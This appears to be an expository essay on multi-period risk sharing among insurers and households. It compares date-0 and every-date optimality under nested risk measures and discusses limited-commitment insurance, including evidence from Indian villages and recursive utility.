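Suppose two insurers both use nested ES at level 0.5. Each loses 3 at date 1 for certain. At date 2 a fair coin toss decides which of them loses 8, and they learn nothing about the result before then. Without sharing, each insurer has a date-0 risk of 3 + 8 = 11. If they share the date-2 loss equally, each has a date-0 risk of 3 + 4 = 7.

Now suppose insurer B lends insurer A an amount c at date 1, and A repays it at date 2. A's losses become 3 − c at date 1 and 4 + c at date 2, and B's become 3 + c and 4 − c. Both still have a risk of 7 at date 0, whatever the size of c.

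Under every nested measure with translation invariance, the dates of an agent's payments have no effect on the agent's date-0 risk. Each agent in effect applies a one-period risk measure, ρ̄, to their total loss. Tam and colleagues conclude that an allocation is date-0 optimal exactly when the agents' totals are Pareto optimal in a one-period economy where each agent has the measure ρ̄ and is endowed with the total of their original losses. Any division of the overall total among the agents is feasible, because they can settle their accounts at the last date. Loans between them can depend on what happens at date 1.

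Acciaio, Föllmer and Penner (2010) had proved a single-agent version in *Risk assessment for uncertain cash flows*. When the last date is fixed, an agent treats sure money at every later date like sure money now if and only if the risk measure depends only on the final total.

In the one-period problem, an allocation of totals is Pareto optimal if and only if it has the lowest sum of risks among individually rational allocations. If another allocation had a lower sum, the agents could adopt it and use sure payments to share the reduction in risk. If no allocation has a lower sum, one agent's risk can fall only if another's rises.

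In effect, the planner gives everyone the same Pareto weight. If the weights were 0.6 and 0.4, moving a sure loss of 1 from the first agent to the second would lower the weighted sum by 0.2, and the planner could repeat this until individual rationality ruled it out. The date-0 optima here all have the same total risk but differ in how the agents share it.

### The test at later dates

An agent's remaining risk at date t is the nested risk of all losses due after t, so it is zero at the last date T. Tam and colleagues call an allocation individually rational at every date if no agent's remaining risk is higher at any node than it would be with their own endowment. One allocation improves on another if it is at least as good for every agent at every node and better for some agent at some node of positive probability. An allocation is every-date optimal if it is individually rational at every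 date and no other allocation with that property improves on it.

In the example, each insurer has a remaining risk of 8 at date 1 if it keeps its own losses. After borrowing c, insurer A has a remaining risk of 4 + c, so c can be at most 4. The same limit applies if A lends to B. Tam and colleagues present such limits as an advantage, because they find it unreasonable for agents to be willing to exchange any amount of cash as long as somebody repays it at the end.

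However, the limit comes from individual rationality alone, not from Pareto optimality. If c rises from 1 to 2, A's remaining risk at date 1 rises from 5 to 6 and B's falls from 3 to 2. Neither allocation is better for both, so both are every-date optimal, as are the allocations from all other loans of up to 4. An economist who wanted to exclude the larger loans could add individual rationality to the date-0 criterion and leave the rest unchanged.

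The limit of 4 is also what A would lose by giving up the insurance at date 2. If each insurer instead faced a sure loss of 4 at date 2, they would have no risk to share, and A would be better off keeping any money it had borrowed, so no loan would be permitted. Individual rationality at every date therefore rules out ordinary lending between people who have nothing to insure, even where a court would make the borrower repay. That restriction makes sense if people can walk away from their debts, as models of limited commitment assume.

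### Working backwards from the last payment

Tam and colleagues find every-date optima by checking one date at a time. An allocation is every-date optimal if and only if, at every date t, the agents cannot gain by changing only the payments due at date t + 1, while keeping all later payments fixed and leaving nobody worse off than with their endowment.

One direction follows from monotonicity. Changing the payments at date t leaves all later risks unchanged and cannot raise any earlier risk. So if the change helps someone at date t, the original allocation was not every-date optimal.

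Conversely, suppose an allocation passes each of these checks, and compare it with any alternative that is at least as good for everyone at every node. At date T − 1 only the last payments remain. Since the allocation passes the check there, the alternative must give every agent the same remaining risk as the original. One date earlier, we can therefore replace the alternative's later payments with the original ones without changing anybody's risk. The two allocations now differ only in the payments of one date, so the next check applies, and the argument continues back to date 0.

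This gives a way to construct an optimal division by working backward through the dates. In the example, the insurers first divide the loss of 8 due at date 2, and the lowest total risk they can reach is 8. They then treat that 8 as though it were due at date 1, along with the 6 they lose then. The lowest total risk at date 0 is therefore 14, or 7 each if they divide it equally.

With uncertainty at date 1, the total remaining risk is a different number at each node. Tam and colleagues combine these numbers using a function ψ that rises whenever the total rises at any node of positive probability. They prove that an allocation is every-date optimal if and only if, at each step, it minimises some such function, subject to individual rationality. The plain average always works as ψ.

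### Losses of 780 and above

To get explicit answers, Tam and colleagues look for comonotone allocations. In one period, an allocation is comonotone if no agent's share of the loss falls when the total loss rises. Policyholders then have no reason to exaggerate their losses. With several periods, Tam and colleagues apply the condition to the sum of each agent's payment and remaining risk.

If spreading a loss out around the same average never makes it less risky to any agent, the agents can replace any allocation with a comonotone one that leaves nobody with more risk at any date. An allocation that is every-date optimal among the comonotone ones is therefore also every-date optimal among all allocations. If the agents strictly dislike extra spread, every optimum is comonotone.

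Their example has two agents and two losses. The first loss, S₁, has an exponential distribution with an average of 200. Once S₁ is known, S₂ has an exponential distribution with an average of S₁, so a large first loss tends to precede a large second one. At date 0, agent 1 uses the average of the worst 10 percent of cases, which is ES at level 0.9 in their notation, and agent 2 uses the plain average. Their measures at date 1 depend on S₁:

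| First loss | Agent 1's measure at date 1 | Agent 2's measure at date 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest 20 percent (up to about 45) | Average | Average |
| Next 40 percent (about 45 to 183) | Worst 10 percent | Average |
| Highest 40 percent (above about 183) | Worst 10 percent | Worst 1 percent |

The solution assigns each layer of the second loss to the agent who gives less weight to the chance that the loss reaches it. Let u be the probability that S₂ exceeds some amount. Averaged over the three rows of the table, agent 1 gives this event a weight of 0.2u + 0.8 × min(10u, 1), and agent 2 gives it 0.6u + 0.4 × min(100u, 1). At u = 50 percent, the weights are 0.9 and 0.7, so agent 2 takes the layer. At u = 1 percent, they are 0.08 and 0.41, so agent 1 takes it. The weights are equal when u is about 5.3 percent, which is about how often S₂ exceeded 780 in 100,000 simulated draws. Agent 2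 therefore bears the first 780 of the second loss, and agent 1 bears the rest.

Agent 2 also bears the whole first loss, because only agent 2 uses the plain average at date 0. At date 1, agent 2 takes over agent 1's remaining risk by paying agent 1 an amount equal to it. This payment is larger after a large first loss, so agent 1 has a reason to exaggerate S₁ by itself, but not the sum of S₁ and the remaining risk. Fixed premiums, which Tam and colleagues leave out of the example, can divide the gains.

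### The odds after the first loss

Tam and colleagues report that the total remaining risk at date 1 is 200, 464.7 or 1074.1 in the three ranges of S₁. These figures use the distribution of S₂ at date 0, before anyone knows S₁. But if S₁ is 30, the average of S₂ is also 30. Both agents use the average in that range, so their total remaining risk should be 30, not 200.

Pesenti and colleagues define one-step measures with the distribution given what the agent knows at the time. For an exponential loss this is easy to calculate, since the average of the worst 10 percent of cases is about 3.3 times the overall average. The results differ a good deal from the reported ones:

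| First loss | Reported total remaining risk | Total with the 780 split, given S₁ | Lowest possible total, given S₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 464.7 | 100.4 | 100 |
| 200 | 1074.1 | 820.5 | 660.5 |
| 400 | 1074.1 | 1321 | 1321 |

The last two columns show that the 780 split is no longer optimal at every node. If S₁ is between 45 and 183, agent 2 uses the average and should bear the whole second loss. If S₁ is above 183, agent 1 has the milder measure and should bear everything above the 90th percentile of S₂, which is about 2.3 times S₁. Either agent can bear the rest. Agent 2 should still bear the first loss. With S₁ at 200, both agents could reduce their risk by abandoning the 780 split. On average, though, the split adds little risk. The total remaining risk under the split averages about 572 over all values of S₁, compared with a lowest possible average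 of about 553.

The assumption behind the comonotone theorems also causes difficulty. It compares losses by their distribution at date 0, so two losses with the same distribution at that date must have equal risk at each node. For example, one loss of 0 or 8 might be decided by a coin toss at date 1 and another by a coin toss at date 2, with both paid at date 2. The two losses have the same distribution at date 0. But at date 1, the ES at level 0.5 is 8 or 0 for the early toss, depending on how it fell, and 8 at both nodes for the late one. Even the plain average violates the assumption, since it is 8 or 0 after the early toss and 4 before the late one.

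The explicit solution also requires an agent's date-1 risk, averaged over the nodes, to depend only on the date-0 distribution. ES fails this requirement, because the average is 4 for the early toss and 8 for the late one. But an agent who uses the date-0 distribution at date 1, as in the example, violates translation invariance for amounts that become known at date 1. Tam and colleagues need that property to move payments between dates.

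A natural fix is to compare losses at each node using the probabilities at that node. The one-period theory then applies to each node separately, and sharing only has to be comonotone across the branches that leave the same node. The definition of every-date optimality and the backward construction don't need to change, because neither uses the assumptions about distributions.

### Whether the two criteria conflict

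An allocation that is optimal at every date could in principle be worse for everyone at date 0 than some alternative. Under the every-date criterion, an alternative counts as better only if it hurts nobody at any node, so one that everyone prefers at date 0 could fail because it makes someone slightly worse off later. Tam and colleagues rule this out in a special case. They prove that with two periods and at least one agent who uses the plain average at date 0, a comonotone every-date optimum is also date-0 optimal among comonotone allocations.

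A more general result, which is not from their paper, is that any every-date optimum on a finite tree is also date-0 optimal. This follows from monotonicity and translation invariance alone, provided that translation invariance also holds for amounts that differ from node to node.

1. An agent's risk at a node depends only on what can still happen there. Suppose two losses agree on every branch after node n and differ by at most K elsewhere. Adding a payment of K at every other node of that date, and nothing at n, makes either loss at least as large as the other. By monotonicity and translation invariance, their risks differ by at most K at the other nodes and are equal at n. Stadje (2018), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Recursive Dynamic Deviation Measures and Risk Sharing*, derives the same property from convexity, for measures of deviation such as the variance.
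2. Given the later payments, an every-date optimum has the lowest possible total remaining risk at each node. Otherwise the agents could adopt a better division of the next payments after that node only, and use sure payments to share the saving. By step 1, this changes no risk at the other nodes of that date, and by monotonicity it raises no risk earlier. Everyone remains at least as well off as before, so individual rationality does not prevent the change.
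3. No other choice of later payments could make the total lower still. At date T − 1 there are no payments after the next ones, so the total is already as low as it can be. One date earlier, the agents in effect divide the next payments plus the total remaining risk after them. *Risk sharing under heterogeneous beliefs without convexity* (2021) notes that the lowest sum of risks that a group can reach is itself monotone in the loss they divide. A higher total remaining risk later therefore cannot produce a lower one now. Repeating this step leads back to date 0.

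The allocation therefore has the lowest possible sum of risks at date 0, which makes it date-0 optimal. This result holds for any number of periods and for allocations that are not comonotone, and it does not require any agent to use the plain average. The choice of ψ also makes no difference, because the agents can minimise total risk at every node at once. Similarly, in continuous time, *Pricing, Hedging and Optimally Designing Derivatives Via Minimization of Risk Measures* (2007) finds that, under mild conditions, minimising two agents' total risk at each moment produces a new dynamic risk measure for the pair.

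An allocation can be optimal at date 0 without being optimal at every date. Examples are the loan of a million and the two insurers who fail to share a loss at a node that does not affect their date-0 values. If the agents' measures are strictly monotone, the insurers' kind of failure cannot occur, and an allocation is every-date optimal if and only if it is date-0 optimal and individually rational at every date. For such agents, the two criteria differ only in that every-date optimality lets people compare the agreement with their own endowment again at later dates.

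### When indifference to loans is reasonable

An agent may be indifferent to the size of a loan simply because it has the kind of cash account that Cheridito and colleagues assume. If B lends insurer A a million at the market rate, A can deposit the money and use the proceeds to repay B.

Acciaio and colleagues make this precise for an agent who can buy bonds of every maturity and whose risk measure always values a bond at its market price. If the interest rate for the coming period is always known in advance and the measure is time consistent, the measure must treat discounted money at all later dates alike. Such an agent isn't myopic, because they have considered every future date and found that the dates of sure payments don't matter.

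There has to be a last date. If time had no end and people were indifferent between receiving money now and at any later date, a debtor could postpone a payment forever. Tam and colleagues avoid this by requiring every loan in their model to be repaid by date T.

The assumption is much less plausible when future interest rates are uncertain. In *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity* (2007), El Karoui and Ravanelli replace translation invariance with a weaker condition, under which a sure amount due later changes today's risk by no more than that amount. Suppose two agents have no other payments at date 2 and think that a unit of money then may be worth anything from 0.9 to 1 today. Each values an uncertain prospect by its worst case. A borrower who receives 100 today and must repay 100 at date 2 values the debt at the full 100 and gains nothing. The lender values the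 repayment at only 90 and loses 10. At date 0 the loan makes the lender worse off and the borrower no better off, so the date-0 criterion alone is enough to rule it out.

Tam and colleagues are right that few real agents would be indifferent to a loan of a million. If an agent dislikes such a loan, the agent's date-0 risk measure ought to reflect that, but a translation-invariant measure can't. Testing at every date limits the loans but doesn't correct the measure, so within those limits the agents are still indifferent at date 0 to how much they lend.

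### Crates instead of money

Strictly concave recursive utility determines the timing of payments at date 0. Suppose Ruth and Omar share every crop evenly, which gives each a utility of 4.47. If Omar lends Ruth 1 crate in the first season and she returns it in the second, Ruth eats 6 crates and then 4, Omar eats 4 and then 6, and each has a utility of 4.45. A loan of 4 crates lowers both utilities to 4.

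More generally, when every agent's utility over whole streams is strictly concave, two different date-0 optima must give at least one agent different utilities. Otherwise the agents could adopt the average of the two allocations, which is feasible, and anyone whose stream differed between them would be better off. Tam and colleagues note that work on recursive utility does not usually assume translation invariance. Their objection to the date-0 criterion therefore doesn't apply to most of the literature they call myopic.

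Economists also can't simply apply the every-date criterion to that literature, because with crates it can conflict with the date-0 criterion. Suppose the farmers split the first crop evenly. If the first season was wet, Ruth gets 6 crates of the second crop and Omar gets 4, whatever the weather in the second season. If it was dry, Ruth gets 4 and Omar gets 6. At date 1 each farmer's own land offers a gamble worth 4 crates, so neither prefers to leave. At date 0 the plan is worth 4.46 crates to each of them, slightly less than the 4.47 from splitting everything evenly.

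Both farmers would therefore choose the even split at date 0. But after a wet first season, switching to it would lower Ruth's value for the next season from 2.45 to 2.24, and after a dry one it would lower Omar's by the same amount. The switch is therefore not an improvement under the every-date criterion. No other change is either, because each farmer's ration is already steady within each node. The original plan thus satisfies the criterion, even though both farmers would reject it at date 0.

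If the farmers had money and translation-invariant measures, Ruth could pay at date 1 for her better prospects after a wet season, and Omar could do the same after a dry one. These payments would cancel the difference between the two plans. Transferring crates instead would make the first season's consumption uneven, which both farmers also dislike. Tam and colleagues define their criterion only for translation-invariant measures, so the farmers are not a counterexample to their theorems. An economist using the criterion with concave recursive utility would also have to require optimality at date 0.

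## When people can leave the arrangement later

Economists who doubt that people will keep their promises have mostly continued to rank plans by the agents' values at date 0, but they exclude any plan that somebody would want to leave at a later node. They describe such agents as having limited commitment, and they call the requirement that staying be at least as good as leaving a participation constraint.

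### The most that Ruth will pay

The farmers agree to split every crop evenly for two seasons. After a wet first season, Ruth would have to hand over 4 of her 9 crates. She would rather leave, which gives her a total utility of 5. If she instead hands over x crates and expects an even split next season, staying gives her a total utility of √(9 − x) + 2.24, so she will hand over at most 1.36 crates.

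But she has little reason to expect an even split next season. That season is the last, so whoever is lucky then loses nothing by keeping their whole crop. Without a court or some other penalty, nobody shares in the last season, so nobody has a reason to share in the first.

Now suppose there is no last season, the farmers discount by β per season, and if either refuses to pay, both live off their own land for good. If the lucky farmer hands over x crates each season, the participation constraint is

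√(9 − x) + [β/(1 − β)] × ½[√(9 − x) + √(1 + x)] ≥ 3 + [β/(1 − β)] × 2

With an even split, the lucky farmer gives up 0.76 units of utility today to gain an expected 0.24 in every later season. That is worthwhile only if β is at least 0.764. Less patient farmers can still insure each other partially:

| β | Largest transfer, up to an even split | Value per season, in sure crates |
| --- | --- | --- |
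| 0.5 or less | 0 | 4.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 4.57 |
| 0.7 | 2.82 | 4.93 |
| 0.764 or more | 4 | 5.00 |

The constraint applies before the lucky farmer pays. A comparison after the payment, like the one Tam and colleagues use, would allow the even split at any positive β.

Outside help can make the farmers worse off. Suppose β is 0.7 and the government forces the lucky farmer to give the other one crate each season. Living alone is now less risky, so the threat of losing the insurance is weaker. The lucky farmer will hand over only 1.51 crates, including the compulsory one, and the value of the arrangement falls from 4.93 to 4.67 crates. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, cite work by Orazio Attanasio and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull that finds public insurance against shocks that hit everyone can also make people worse off.

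### Changing the weights as little as possible

In a 1988 model of wages, Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall worked out how such agreements change over time. A risk-averse worker can quit at any date and take the going wage, which varies at random, and a risk-neutral employer can replace the worker with someone else at that wage. The agreed wage stays the same until either the worker or the employer would rather leave, and then changes just enough to make that party stay.

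Ligon and colleagues extend the rule to two households that insure each other. Let λ be Ruth's Pareto weight divided by Omar's. At the next node it becomes

λ′ = (λ + φ)/(1 + χ)

where φ is positive only if Ruth's participation constraint binds, and χ only if Omar's does. If neither would leave, λ stays the same. If Ruth would leave, λ rises until she is just willing to stay. In Anderson's economies, by contrast, the weights move because of attitudes to risk, although everyone is committed to the plan.

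To see the rule at work, add a mild season, in which each farmer picks 5 crates. Let the three kinds of season be equally likely and β be 0.75. The farmers start with equal weights:

| Season | Ruth picks | Ruth eats | Ruth's weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 5 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| Wet | 9 | 6.18 | 0.56 |
| Mild | 5 | 6.18 | 0.56 |
| Dry | 1 | 3.82 | 0.44 |
| Mild | 5 | 3.82 | 0.44 |

In the mild season after the wet one, Omar gives Ruth 1.18 crates although their harvests are equal, in effect repaying her for her help. The lucky farmer gives more when she can expect repayment. Ruth hands over 2.82 crates in a wet season, but would hand over at most 2.24 if the farmers always ate their own crops in mild seasons. The dry season then cancels the debt, because Omar's constraint binds and Ruth's ration no longer depends on what happened before. Ligon and colleagues note that with other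 income patterns, the household with the smaller harvest can even repay the one with the larger.

Here "feasible" means that nobody would leave, and the argument for testing only at date 0 still works. Ligon and colleagues point out that if a later change helps both farmers and gives neither a reason to leave afterwards, it also makes them more willing to stay at earlier nodes.

Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, shows that incomplete insurance is always suboptimal in the long run if people are patient enough, and always optimal if they are less patient. The patience required can be high when losses are rare. Ligon and colleagues give an example with logarithmic utility in which each household has a 10 percent chance of losing half its income in any period. Full insurance requires a β of about 0.965, and no insurance is possible below about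 0.855.

### Limits on debt

Alvarez and Jermann's *Efficiency, Equilibrium, and Asset Pricing with Risk of Default* (2000) shows how a market can produce these allocations. People trade claims on every node, but each person faces a limit on how much they can owe there. In an earlier version, *Asset Pricing when Risk Sharing is Limited by Default* (1998), the limit is the debt at which a person is indifferent between repaying and living off their own income for good. This is the loosest limit that prevents default, and a tighter one would block useful insurance.

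These debt limits lower interest rates. With only wet and dry seasons and β at 0.7, a sure crate next season would cost 0.70 crates today if the farmers could commit themselves. With the limits it costs about 0.80, so the interest rate per season falls from 43 to 26 percent. The lucky farmer wants to save for a bad season, but the other farmer can't borrow more, because a farmer who owed more would refuse to repay after a good season.

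### Three Indian villages

Ligon and colleagues tested the theory on three villages in southern India, using six years of data on 34 to 36 households in each. Starting from each household's first-year spending on food and clothing, they used its income and the village total to predict its later spending under four models. In the first, each household consumes its own income, and in the second, the village insures everyone fully. The third, a static model, has participation constraints, but its transfers don't depend on past ones. The fourth, a dynamic model, uses the rule for λ.

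| Village | Own income | Full insurance | Static | Dynamic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aurepalle | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Shirapur | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Kanzara | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The figures are correlations between the logarithms of predicted and actual consumption. The dynamic model has the highest correlation in every case, but it has three estimated parameters, compared with one for full insurance and none for own income. Its advantage over the static model is small, so these correlations provide little evidence about whether past transfers matter.

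Changes in consumption are a more direct test. When a household's share of village income changed, its share of consumption changed on average by 28 percent as much in Aurepalle, 12 percent in Shirapur and 13 percent in Kanzara. Under full insurance, its share of consumption would not have changed. When Ligon and colleagues fitted the dynamic model to these changes, it gave responses of about 12.5, 12.5 and 13 percent. These are close to the actual responses in Shirapur and Kanzara, but less than half the actual response in Aurepalle. In a separate regression on the three villages together, income explained almost none of the model's remaining errors.

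However, the version that fits changes in consumption predicts more inequality than there was, with too much consumption for richer households. In the version that fits levels of consumption, consumption hardly responds to income. Ligon and colleagues also had to ignore saving, although recorded income in Aurepalle was between 1.6 and 2.9 times recorded consumption. The evidence against full insurance is fairly strong, but households that save on their own could produce some of the same patterns as households that threaten to leave.

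Other researchers have varied the assumptions about enforcement. Dubois, Jullien and Magnac (2008), in *Formal and Informal Risk Sharing in LDCs*, estimate a model of village economies in which households use both formal contracts and self-enforcing agreements. *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply* (2026) develops tests for European households. With full commitment, household members' Pareto weights never change. Without commitment, the weights depend only on current news, such as a change in wages. With limited commitment, they also depend on past weights.

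### Leaving together

The threat to end the insurance forever is not very credible, because after a refusal both farmers would gain by insuring each other again. Ligon and colleagues answer that the farmers can punish a refusal without giving up the insurance. If Ruth refuses to pay, they move to the efficient arrangement that is worst for her. She then does no better than she would without insurance, and Omar has no reason to renegotiate because he gets all the gains. In this model, the punishment leaves the limits on transfers unchanged.

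This answer does not cover larger groups, where several households could leave together and go on insuring one another. Bold, in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing*, finds it inconsistent to assume that a whole group can coordinate but its subgroups can't. Allowing subgroups to leave may also improve the fit with village data. When one household in a large group is lucky enough to be tempted to leave, the others each give up some consumption to keep it. Its consumption jumps, while an unlucky household's consumption falls only by its share of what the others give up. *Risk-sharing in Village Economies Revisited* reports that consumption in village-sized groups should therefore respond more to income gains than to losses, which the data contradict. The groups that can survive when subgroups are free to leave are much smaller than a village, and in small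 groups the two responses are equal.

More trust isn't always an advantage either. Cole, Krueger and colleagues (2020) find that when people coordinate better on cooperation, groups form more easily, but so do breakaway groups. The members of a group that forms can end up worse off.

If people also have private information, participation constraints don't capture everything that a lack of commitment implies. In *Risk Sharing Under Limited Commitment and Private Information*, Caramp and Passadore therefore require contracts to be renegotiation-proof.

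### What recursive utility changes

Most of this work assumes additive utility, which makes it hard to tell whether people stay because they dislike risk or because they dislike uneven consumption. Return to wet and dry seasons only, and let the farmers have constant-elasticity recursive utility. The smallest β at which they can sustain an even split is then:

| α (risk) | ρ (time) | Smallest β for an even split |
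| --- | --- | --- |
| ½ | ½ | 0.76 |
| −1 | ½ | 0.57 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The middle row shows that greater risk aversion alone accounts for about a third of the fall in β between the first and last rows. The rest occurs because a farmer who keeps 9 crates now and lives alone later also faces more uneven consumption over time. An economist who compared only the first and last rows, which are both additive, might attribute the whole fall to greater risk aversion.

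Armstrong (2026), in *An ergodic theorem for multi-period mutual insurance*, allows a wide class of time-consistent preferences, which need not be additive. The paper assumes that people in the same circumstances can break their contracts and leave together, that markets can insure every risk people share, and that there is a last date. As the group grows, the utility each person can obtain approaches a single value that depends only on that person's circumstances and preferences. One-period contracts are enough to reach this value, so long-term contracts add nothing.

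With two farmers, the lucky one pays because of the promise of future help. In Armstrong's large groups, a long-term promise cannot give some people more without giving others less, and the others could leave and insure one another. Armstrong applies this to British pensions, whose members have a legal right to transfer out, and concludes that schemes spreading market risk across generations would not be stable. The result depends on time consistency and on everyone preferring more wealth to less, but not on risk aversion.

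### Limiting plans or ranking them

Under limited commitment, a planner rules out plans that someone would later choose to leave, then ranks the rest by their date-0 values alone. The every-date criterion also uses later preferences to rank plans. The farmers' plan to divide the second crop 6 to 4 in favour of whoever was lucky in the first season satisfies this criterion, although both farmers prefer an even split at date 0. With participation constraints alone, a planner would choose the even split if he knew that both farmers would stay under it.

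But participation constraints don't prevent waste. When the two insurers fail to share a loss at a node that doesn't affect their date-0 values, each is exactly as well off there as with its own endowment, so neither has a reason to leave. The every-date criterion does rule out their arrangement.

If a court will enforce the agreement, participation constraints are unnecessary. Ruth may want to leave after a wet season, but she can't, and being bound made her better off at date 0. If nobody can enforce the agreement, an even split between farmers with a β of 0.7 will collapse after the first harvest. Participation constraints fit this case because they describe which agreements the farmers can carry out, without changing what counts as better for them.

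A court might also enforce the agreement unless both farmers ask to change it, so one farmer's regret alone would have no effect. If both may later want a change, as in Donaldson and Selden's example, they should use their date-0 values to choose among the plans that they will not later agree to rewrite.

Ranking plans by their later values needs a further reason. For example, a regulator may care about an insurer's remaining risk at every date. If the regulator only sets a maximum for that risk, this restricts which plans are allowed but does not rank them. Ranking plans by their values at every date becomes relevant when the regulator also wants the insurer to reduce its risk below the maximum whenever this would not increase anyone's risk at any date.
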